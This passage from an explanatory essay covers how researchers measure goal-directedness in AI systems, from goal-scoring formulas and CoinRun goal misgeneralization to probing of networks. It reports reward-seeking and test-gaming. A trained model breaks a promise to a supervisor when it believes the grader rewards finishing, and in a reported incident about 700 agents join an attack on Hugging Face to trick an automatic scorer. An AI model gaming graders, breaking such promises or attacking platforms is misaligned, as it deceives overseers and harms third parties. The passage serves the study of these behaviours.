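We could do so if the new conditions were more like the old ones. Suppose that nine patients in ten already had that level of blood pressure, that B helped eight of those nine, and that A failed seven of them. The lower limit would then be 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so we could be sure the AI would not prescribe A. Bellot and colleagues also proved that watching a system in several environments gives tighter limits. They proved too that if the system learns only that something has changed, but not how, we can never rule out any action.

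These limits apply when we know what the AI is trying to achieve. If it instead pursues its own internal measure of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official test does, the range widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.64, 0.82]. If we don't know how the two measures are related, the range is [−1, 1], and we can learn nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will do.

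These are worst-case results that allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange. A doctor would know something about how blood pressure affects the disease, and Bellot and colleagues show that such knowledge narrows the range. The theorems therefore imply that predictions about new conditions depend on something besides the observed behaviour, not that they will usually be wrong.

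### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how far a system behaves as if it had a goal. It starts from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. The measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is roughly how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random.

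To get predictions out of a goal, they give each outcome a number, its *utility*. They then suppose that the system is more likely to take actions with higher utility U:

P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / (the sum of exp(β × U) over all available actions)

The number β stands for how reliably the system acts on the goal. If β is 0 it chooses at random, and if β is very large it almost always takes the best action. (They use this formula because, among all policies that do equally well by the goal, it gives the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about how the system works.) For a single decision with n available actions, the score is

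MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(action taken) − log(1/n)]

For a series of decisions, U also has to take account of what can happen later, and the differences add up.

Suppose that a mouse in the middle of a passage can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes to the cheese a proportion q of the time. The best choice of β makes the predicted proportion equal to q, so the score is

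q × ln q + (1 − q) × ln(1 − q) + ln 2

| Goes to the cheese | Calculation | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | −0.693 + 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | −0.325 + 0.693 | About 0.37 |
| 100% of the time | 0 + 0.693 | About 0.69 |

We can read the score as an amount of evidence, measured in *nats*. A nat is a unit of information like a bit, but with natural logarithms. If the mouse goes to the cheese nine times out of ten, those ten choices give about 3.7 nats of evidence, so they are about forty times more probable under the cheese hypothesis than under coin-tossing.

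A mouse that never goes to the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and say that one could put a minus sign in front of the score of any system that does worse than chance. Without the sign, a high score shows that the mouse's response to the cheese is not due to chance, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

If we don't know a system's goal, we can search for the utility function with the highest score. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a four-by-ten grid without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the agent's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the best score from a search over possible goals hardly changed, going from 34.3 to 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest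 part of the goal area, so the best-scoring goal was narrower than the one they had rewarded.

We also have to limit which goals we search over, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, as the chess program would for the goal of making exactly its own moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. We have to choose something further off that the text might affect, such as whether a customer buys a product, and we may miss a goal the model has if we choose the wrong thing.

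MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a mouse can affect the cheese only through a lever, its score for moving the lever is at least as high as its score for getting the cheese. They see this as an advantage, because we can detect a goal that concerns next week without waiting until then. But it also means that a high score for the lever doesn't show that the mouse cares about levers. We would need something like outcome devaluation to show that.

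### Agents and devices

Choosing at random is a weak rival to compare a goal with. McDougall's critics did not think that wasps acted at random. They thought that wasps had reflexes. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a test that takes this alternative seriously. It compares how probable a system's movements would be if it were an *agent*, which pursues a goal, and if it were a *device*, which simply reacts to its inputs. If we start with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

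P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The agents they considered headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The devices chose each move from only two facts, the previous move and what was in the square ahead. The figures below are the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so the lower figure marks the better explanation:

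| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the odds are over 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout path also favours an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would probably not have got there. Both results match what most people would say.

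The results also depend on which agents and devices Orseau and colleagues put on the list. The agent's figure for the path that changes direction is 30.3 only because they allowed agents to switch goals. With a fixed goal it is 92.1, and the triangle counts as a device. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, which someone might say the wall-following triangle wants to do. A device with a memory might also explain some of the paths that seemed to need an agent.

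Still, Orseau and colleagues' test is better for a case like the spider-hunting wasp. Stocking a nest is very far from random, so she would score well on MEG in ordinary conditions. Their test would compare how well her movements fit a goal with how well they fit a routine of bringing roughly a set number of spiders and then closing the cell. The routine predicts her movements better once someone starts emptying the cell.

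### Trying and being able

Both tests make clumsy systems look less goal-directed. A mouse with a cold finds less cheese than a healthy one, but it may want cheese just as much. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this effect by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all of its relevant abilities:

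goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance)

A model scores 1 if it does as well as it can, even if it does not do very well, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

Researchers tested eight language models on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured that well when building. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would give it 17 cm, and it actually builds 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

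In another task, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes thought but no measuring. In a harder version they also had to build the towers, while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they may have fallen slightly short when they had to gather information. Models often fell short because they took too few measurements. Urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks. All eight models are now well out of date, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

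The method is a practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann because it estimates ability separately instead of inferring it from the same behaviour. It still assumes that the model does its best on the separate task. If the model were careless there, the method would underestimate its ability, and its score on the main task would rise. Ability may also drop when a task gets longer and more complicated, which could look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues considered this and report that their measure is different from the deterioration that comes with longer inputs.

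A low score does not show what else, if anything, the model was pursuing. A model that measured each block once might have been fully committed to building a decent tower quickly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) approaches this problem by varying the agent's surroundings as well as testing its ability. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but was less reliable when the task got harder or when it met goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. Distraction by such cues is at least a clue to what was competing with the official goal.

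### Missing cheese and extra mice

Rajcic and Søgaard support their denial that goal-directedness can be measured objectively with several awkward examples for these scores.

In one, there is no cheese in the maze. Wandering about then does as well as searching carefully, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of *evidence*, and warn that a lack of evidence is not a lack of goal-directedness. A maze without cheese provides no evidence about cheese, and the remedy is to put some in. (Everitt and colleagues' formula gives 0/0 in this case, which at least cannot be mistaken for a result.)

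In another example, the cheese has become a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so here too random movement does as well as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how we set up the model, and suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach might handle such cases better. Again, it seems enough to say that this environment is a poor test of the mouse's goals.

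Their question of how finely to describe a goal, which also arose for outcome devaluation, is more serious. It mattered for the agent on the grid, where the best-scoring goal covered only the nearest squares. MacDermott and colleagues could block those squares and see whether the agent goes to the others. If it does, it had the broader goal, or at least a second choice.

They also object that the formal models behind MEG contain only one agent. In their example, two mice are after the same cheese, and each takes account of what the other does. Arrows then run in both directions between the mice's decisions, forming a loop, which these models do not allow. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the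 number of possible decisions.

One reply is that dividing time into short steps would remove the loop, because two mice that move at the same moment cannot each see the other's move first. But each mouse would still be guessing the other's plans. A researcher can also treat the first mouse as part of the second's surroundings and score only the second. This works as long as the first mouse keeps behaving the same way, but the score might be quite different with another partner. This limitation matters for AI systems that constantly interact with people and with each other.

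### Fit and disposition

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such scores can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. An interpretationist might see little difference between the model's fit and a property of the system, because on that view having a goal mostly means being well predicted by it.

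The score depends on the model, so the mouse has one score for cheese, another for levers and another for turning left. These scores are still facts about the mouse, just as a train's speed relative to the track and its speed relative to a passing car are both facts about how the train is moving. Once we have fixed the choices, the surroundings and the candidate goal, the score depends on the mouse.

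A dispositional goal is largely a matter of how the mouse would behave in other surroundings, which the score doesn't measure. Suppose a yellow lamp is always beside the cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese every time scores 0.69 for cheese and 0.69 for the lamp. If we now place the lamp at random and the mouse follows it, its score for the lamp stays at 0.69 and its score for cheese falls to 0, even though the mouse hasn't changed. The first score for cheese correctly measured fit in those conditions but was misleading about the mouse's disposition.

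MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem, which also arises when a trained system's goal generalises wrongly. They suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might still predict behaviour when the experimenter changes the conditions. This is close to the stricter reading of Wright's "because", on which the mouse goes left for the sake of cheese only if it would stop when going left no longer led to cheese. A score that stays high across many such changes is good evidence of a dispositional goal, though Bellot and colleagues' theorems still apply to untested conditions.

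## Whether training leaves one stored objective or many tendencies

Even good evidence that a trained system has a goal in the dispositional sense does not show what training produced inside the system to cause its behavior.

Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever it drops litter into a bin. The trained network might contain a representation of litter being in bins and plan how to bring that about in whatever room the robot is in. Or it might have many separate tendencies, such as reaching for nearby crumpled paper and heading for a bin when its gripper is full. Either robot would keep an ordinary floor clean. Researchers in *AI alignment*, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, have argued for both possibilities.

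### A network that searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training program is an optimizer because it searches for weights that earn reward, but the network it produces may not be one. Similarly, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a shape that would work, but the cap itself does no searching.

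If the network does search, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective a *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) In one example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it reached a maze with a blue door.

Their argument goes roughly like this:

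1. Training favours weights that earn high reward.
2. If the tasks vary enough, a network that searches for a good action in each new situation will earn more than one with ready-made responses.
3. A network that searches needs an objective by which to compare its options.
4. Training tests that objective only in the situations that come up during training.

Conclusion: varied training may produce a network that pursues an objective of its own, which may differ from the reward function.

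Hubinger and colleagues support the second premise with a simple model. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can do a total of P bits of selecting, where each bit halves the number of policies still in the running. The network can do x bits of searching for itself when it meets a situation, but giving it that ability uses up f(x) of training's bits. Each situation then gets

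(P − f(x)) / N + x

because training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, while the network can apply its whole search to the one in front of it.

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training, so the network can have at most 20 bits of search. With ten situations, ready-made responses get 100 bits each, while a network that relies entirely on search has 20 bits for each situation. With a thousand situations, ready-made responses get one bit each, but the searching network still has 20.

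The model exaggerates the advantage of searching, because real situations overlap. A robot that grabs paper in one kitchen can grab it in the same way in most others. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that training usually improves a network in small steps, and half a search procedure may be useless. They add that searching takes time, so training that penalises slow answers favours ready-made ones. In 2019 they thought that most networks were probably collections of rules of thumb, though researchers have since found signs of planning inside some networks.

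### Strengthening what worked

The AI researcher Alex Turner started from what reward does to a network. In a 2022 essay called "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", he criticised the assumption that an agent trained by reward will end up pursuing reward. He and Quintin Pope went on to describe an agent's values as "shards", tendencies that particular contexts set off. Their case runs roughly as follows:

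1. Reward changes a network's weights, but the network need never receive the reward or know about it.
2. Each change strengthens whatever processing led to the successful action, mostly for situations like the one in which it occurred.
3. Processing that responds to crumpled paper can earn the robot plenty of reward without representing reward or any other overall aim.

Conclusion: training can leave a collection of tendencies with no single objective behind them.

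In both arguments, a network need not pursue its reward. Hubinger and colleagues use the analogy of evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though some people decide not to have children. The arguments differ on whether to expect one objective that governs most of what the system does.

Neither conclusion rules the other out. Turner's third premise shows only that a network *can* function without an overall aim. A tendency can also involve planning. For example, the robot might plan its route carefully whenever it is carrying litter and never plan anything else.

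Still, the pure versions predict different behavior when the robot is in a spotless room with a full bin. If it searches for ways to get as much litter as possible into bins, it may tip out the bin and start again. If it only has tendencies that litter sets off, it will probably do nothing, because there is no litter in sight. The searching robot might also be the only one to make a bin out of a cardboard box, if it knew how.

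### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example of a trained agent that competently does the wrong thing. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level.

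The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It ran past the coin much less often when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

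Scores from such an experiment are hard to interpret because an agent running right often bumps into the coin. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference might reflect a weak attraction to coins, or just greater skill at staying alive.

So did the agent want to reach the end of the level, or was it only disposed to run right? Langosco and colleagues made a start on this by letting it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. This counts against the idea that it wanted to be at the wall, but not against the idea that it wanted to get as far right as it could. Two further trials would help:

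| Trial | Wants to be at the end wall | Wants to get as far right as possible | Is disposed to run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can pass through the end wall | Stops there or comes back | Goes through | Goes through |
| The only way on starts with a detour to the left | Takes the detour | Takes the detour | Keeps pushing right |
| The level is a mirror image, with the end on the left | Goes left | Stays near the start | Pushes against the wall behind it |

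The detour is the most useful trial because it blocks the usual route and leaves another open. But an agent that failed it might want to get to the right and not know how to turn back. Researchers could address this by training a new agent on levels that sometimes require a detour. That agent would probably learn to turn back, but this would show only that the answer depends on the training. Hubinger and colleagues would expect this, since on their account more varied levels make searching more worthwhile.

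Looking for an agent's goal in one part of its network can also mislead researchers. The training method included a *critic*, a part that learns to predict future reward so that the training program can judge the agent's actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A researcher who relied on the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the agent ran straight through it.

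Separate tendencies better explain what happened in another of their games. An agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was useful to pick up every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. A tendency to approach anything that looks like a key explains this easily, whereas an agent that wanted keys and understood the game would have no reason to do it.

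Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. All of these agents were small networks trained only on their games. The robot's designers might reasonably ask whether a system trained on a great deal of text about how engineers train AI would turn out the same way.

### Opposed beliefs about a grader

Modern language models are trained on text that discusses reward, and in much of their training an automatic *grader* scores what they do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to pursue the grader's approval. They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, so they call a model *reward-seeking* only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

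A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as the two agree. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature, f, while some other authority prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The feature might be a harmless matter of programming style, such as writing a loop in one form and not another. They then gave both copies ordinary tasks and calculated

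grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why one set of documents would not be enough. A model that had read only that graders like f might use it more because it had recently read about f, or because it assumed that users would like f too. In this experiment, both copies of the model read about both forms, and each had to favor one party's preference over another's.

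They applied the method to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not complete the task without it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
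| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended very heavily on what it predicted would earn reward. The average grader gap also tended to rise during training across 14 sets of programming tasks, though the size of the trend varied between sets. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

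This closely resembles outcome devaluation, though Højmark and colleagues present it as a measure of reward-seeking. Away from the task, they changed what the model had learned, and then they looked at what it did, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats. Like the rats, the model had to combine two things that it had learned separately. A fixed habit would not have changed. In one of the researchers' examples, a model cheats by marking every difficult test to be skipped, without considering how anyone will score it. New beliefs about the grader should not change that model's behavior.

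The resemblance is limited because making the pellets nasty changed the value of the outcome, whereas the documents changed which behaviour would lead to approval. That is closer to testing Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion than their desire criterion. For a fuller equivalent, researchers could convince a model that the grader's verdict no longer has consequences. The model should then stop pleasing the grader if it wanted approval only to avoid being modified, but continue if it wanted approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the published method doesn't distinguish these two motives.

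They checked the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. They trained three copies of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy's largest gap favoured the party it had been trained to please. A version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

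It is less clear whether reward training usually has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reward training, but did not find the effect. This was a single attempt made during a training course, so we can't tell from it whether the method failed or Olmo is different.

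The o3 results don't fully fit either picture. One belief about the grader affected what the model did in many different tasks, which is hard to explain if the model has only a separate tendency for each kind of task. By McDougall's rule for peccaries and hares, behaviours that change together probably have something in common. But this doesn't show that the model searches through its options, or that approval is its only goal. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might think about graders when a task resembles its training and rely on other rules of thumb in ordinary chat. A representation of the grader could therefore be part of one tendency among many.

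### Which tendencies spread

Turner's account implies that tendencies compete during training, so it would help to know which ones prevail. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. One such pressure might come from task variety. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

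Simple arithmetic makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 tasks of ten kinds. A trick that works for only one kind can earn reward about 1,000 times. If there are a thousand kinds, each trick can earn reward only about ten times. The strategy of working out what the grader wants has 10,000 chances in either case. The reasoning is much the same as in Hubinger and colleagues' model, with a general strategy in place of a search.

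In the toy model that *Physics of RL* uses, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The variety required, plotted against that initial rarity, is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety must be multiplied by about the same amount.

In CoinRun, more variety made the agent pursue what its designers wanted because, when the coin was placed away from the end of the level, an agent that ran to the end lost reward. Ordinary training does not separate the grader's approval from reward in this way. More variety can therefore remove mistaken goals that sometimes lose reward, but it gives training no way to penalise a model that correctly works out what the grader wants.

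For the same reason, a prediction that reward-seeking will spread doesn't establish exactly what a model wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also consider similar motivations that are at least as plausible. A model that wants a high score now and one that wants developers to keep it in use might earn equally high scores throughout training.

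### A motive in a real incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators then had to work out what the agents were trying to achieve. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their review.

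METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' own reasoning, though some were looking for solutions or useful resources. It also fits their situation, because many were already confident that nobody could complete their task honestly, and so had little reason to look for an answer.

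The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they went to great lengths to get round this check. OpenAI had not included one, and a method the agents had found within hours would have worked. Their efforts followed what they believed about the scorer rather than what it did, which is good evidence that they represented the scorer. They got their false belief from reading a paper about the test, whereas in Højmark and colleagues' experiment the researchers introduced the false belief themselves.

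A desire for a high score does not explain everything, however. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", which looks like a second motive. Yet the recruiting agents often chose volunteers that had little time left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. The volunteers may have been generous, or they may have helped because they had nothing to lose. A better test would have been an equally urgent request to an agent with a good chance of passing its own task.

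The number of agents also adds less evidence than it seems to. Most of the activity came from copies of one internal model, so 700 agents with the same motive are more like one person on 700 occasions than 700 people.

Written reasoning is useful evidence of a motive, but a model can act on beliefs it never writes down, and its actions do not always match what it writes. The investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not check the agents' motives by changing a belief and running the agents again. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They could therefore say a good deal about what motivated the agents that week, but much less about the lasting disposition behind it. According to The Decoder, METR had urged companies shortly before the investigation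 to study how such motives arise from training.

### Predicting what a system will do next

Suppose a company gives a model like these an unfamiliar job, such as running a warehouse. If one stored objective governs the model's behaviour, knowing that objective is more useful for predicting what it will do than any list of what it has done before. Someone who knew the objective was a high score could predict that the model would look for whatever the company measures, and perhaps alter the stock records if that was easier than finding the missing boxes, even if it had never altered one before. The prediction would still depend on what the model believed about the warehouse, but a model that was good at searching for ways to meet its objective would find some that its developers had not thought of.

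If the model has many tendencies instead, its behavior depends on which of them the warehouse triggers. It might cheat on the monthly targets, because they resemble the tests in its training, but be scrupulous with a customer on the phone. Its individual mistakes would be harder to predict. They would also be less likely to add up to a plan, since the tendency to cheat on targets need not be related to how it treats customers.

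The two pictures also lead to different expectations about corrective training. Suppose the company catches the model altering records and trains it to stop. If the model has separate tendencies, it may stop altering stock records but still alter expense claims, so the company would have to find each problem and train it away. If the model has a stored objective, the training might change that objective and make the model more honest everywhere. Or, as Højmark and colleagues fear, it might only teach the model that somebody is checking the stock records.

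## Looking for goals inside trained systems

A company that catches its model altering stock records might look inside the model to try to find out why. Engineers can examine a network far more thoroughly than neuroscientists can examine a rat's brain, because they can record every activation and change any of them. But activations are numbers, and the engineers still have to work out whether any of them represent a goal.

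### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information out of a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a robot's network registers that a lamp is on. They run the robot many times, record the activations from one layer, and label each recording "on" or "off". The simplest kind of probe, a *linear* one, gives each answer a score

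score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where the g's are the activations and the w's are the probe's own weights, with a separate set for each answer. Training adjusts the weights until the correct answer usually has the higher score. The researchers then test the probe on new recordings.

A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, the robot might have one unit that steers it and is positive when food is on the left and negative when food is on the right. A second unit might be positive when the lamp is on but have no connection to anything else. A probe could read the lamp's state perfectly from the second unit, though the robot would behave the same without that unit. A powerful probe can also mislead by computing the answer itself. If it receives a whole maze as input, it may learn to solve mazes, and its success is then little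 evidence about what the network computes.

In an *intervention*, researchers change some activations while the network is running and see how this affects its behaviour. Reversing the food unit sends the robot the other way, so the robot uses that unit. But reversing a unit that drives the left wheel would also change the robot's course, even though that unit represents nothing about food. Researchers therefore need both methods, and the behaviour has to change in the way they would expect if the unit represented what they think it does.

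The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects the two methods with two ideas about what makes a state represent something: the information it carries, and how the system uses it. He describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on Othello. A probe could read from the network's activations which squares held black pieces and which held white. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe would read a black piece as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. This is good evidence that the network used a representation of the board, but it isn't evidence of a goal, because the board is only what the network plays on.

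### A language model in a maze

Goal-directedness in a language model is harder to study than a board position. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, tests GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid written in symbols and had to get from A to G in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floor to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest.

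In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves, but 75% of them were towards the key. In other grids, which had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained how keys work and stressed that the model had to pick up the key before it could open a door.

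The researchers then trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Each probe used these activations to predict whether the square at a given pair of coordinates contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The better probe, a small neural network, was right about 70 to 75% of the time. It was poor at identifying walls and often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but its top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two squares off.

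A linear probe was right only 39% of the time. This may be partly because of what the researchers trained it to find. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that probes of Othello networks gave very different results when researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Perhaps GPT-OSS-20B represents the goal's position relative to itself, and a linear probe trained to find that relative position would do better.

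Next, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's mistakes come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a sensible way to separate a false belief from a missing goal, but the 58% is weaker evidence than it seems, because some wrong moves would be correct on the decoded map by chance. Suppose G is straight above A on open floor, and the probe places G one column too far to the right. Only "up" is correct on the real grid, but "right" is just as good on the decoded map. A model that chose at random among the three wrong moves would then make a correct move on the decoded map a third of the time.

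The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%). Most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one (87% on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest). So the model evidently had information about the grid that the probe missed.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard here, because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares. Probes could also estimate the distance to the goal, with an average error of about three steps. After the model reasoned, probes predicted the next few moves more accurately,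 but their accuracy at reading the map fell from 75% to 60%.

The interventions gave weaker results. The researchers made pairs of small grids in which A or G was in a different place, so that the best moves differed. While the model worked on one grid, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other (*activation patching*). Doing this in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing the activations in every layer did change it, either at the grid symbols or just before the answer. But replacing them at the grid symbols is close to showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer is close to replacing the answer itself. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across many layers, and they regard the causal question as open.

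Most of these findings concern how the model represents its environment. The decoded map includes the square marked G, but a model told to avoid G would also need to represent its location. The decoded moves and distance come closer to a represented goal, since they relate to where the model is heading. A more direct test would use the same grid with different instructions, such as "go to G" and "go to K". Researchers could look for activity that differs between the two cases, swap it, and see whether the model heads for the other square. Even this test would only find a goal given in the prompt, while the company with the altered stock records is worried about goals that nobody put there.

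### Changing a plan

Interventions have worked much better on a smaller network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of how boxes move and no built-in planning procedure. They wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway, or whether it relied on stored estimates of which actions lead to reward, like the simpler of the two lever-pressing systems.

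For each square on the board, the researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether the player would later step there and from which direction, and another to predict whether the player would push a box off that square and which way. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet did far better than a probe that received the board itself. Together, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the network seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate, as if the network were using the extra time to plan.

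They then made puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's own weights for a chosen answer to the activations for a square:

new activations = old activations + w(answer)

They added "never" along the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of a similar size. These are the success rates:

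| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
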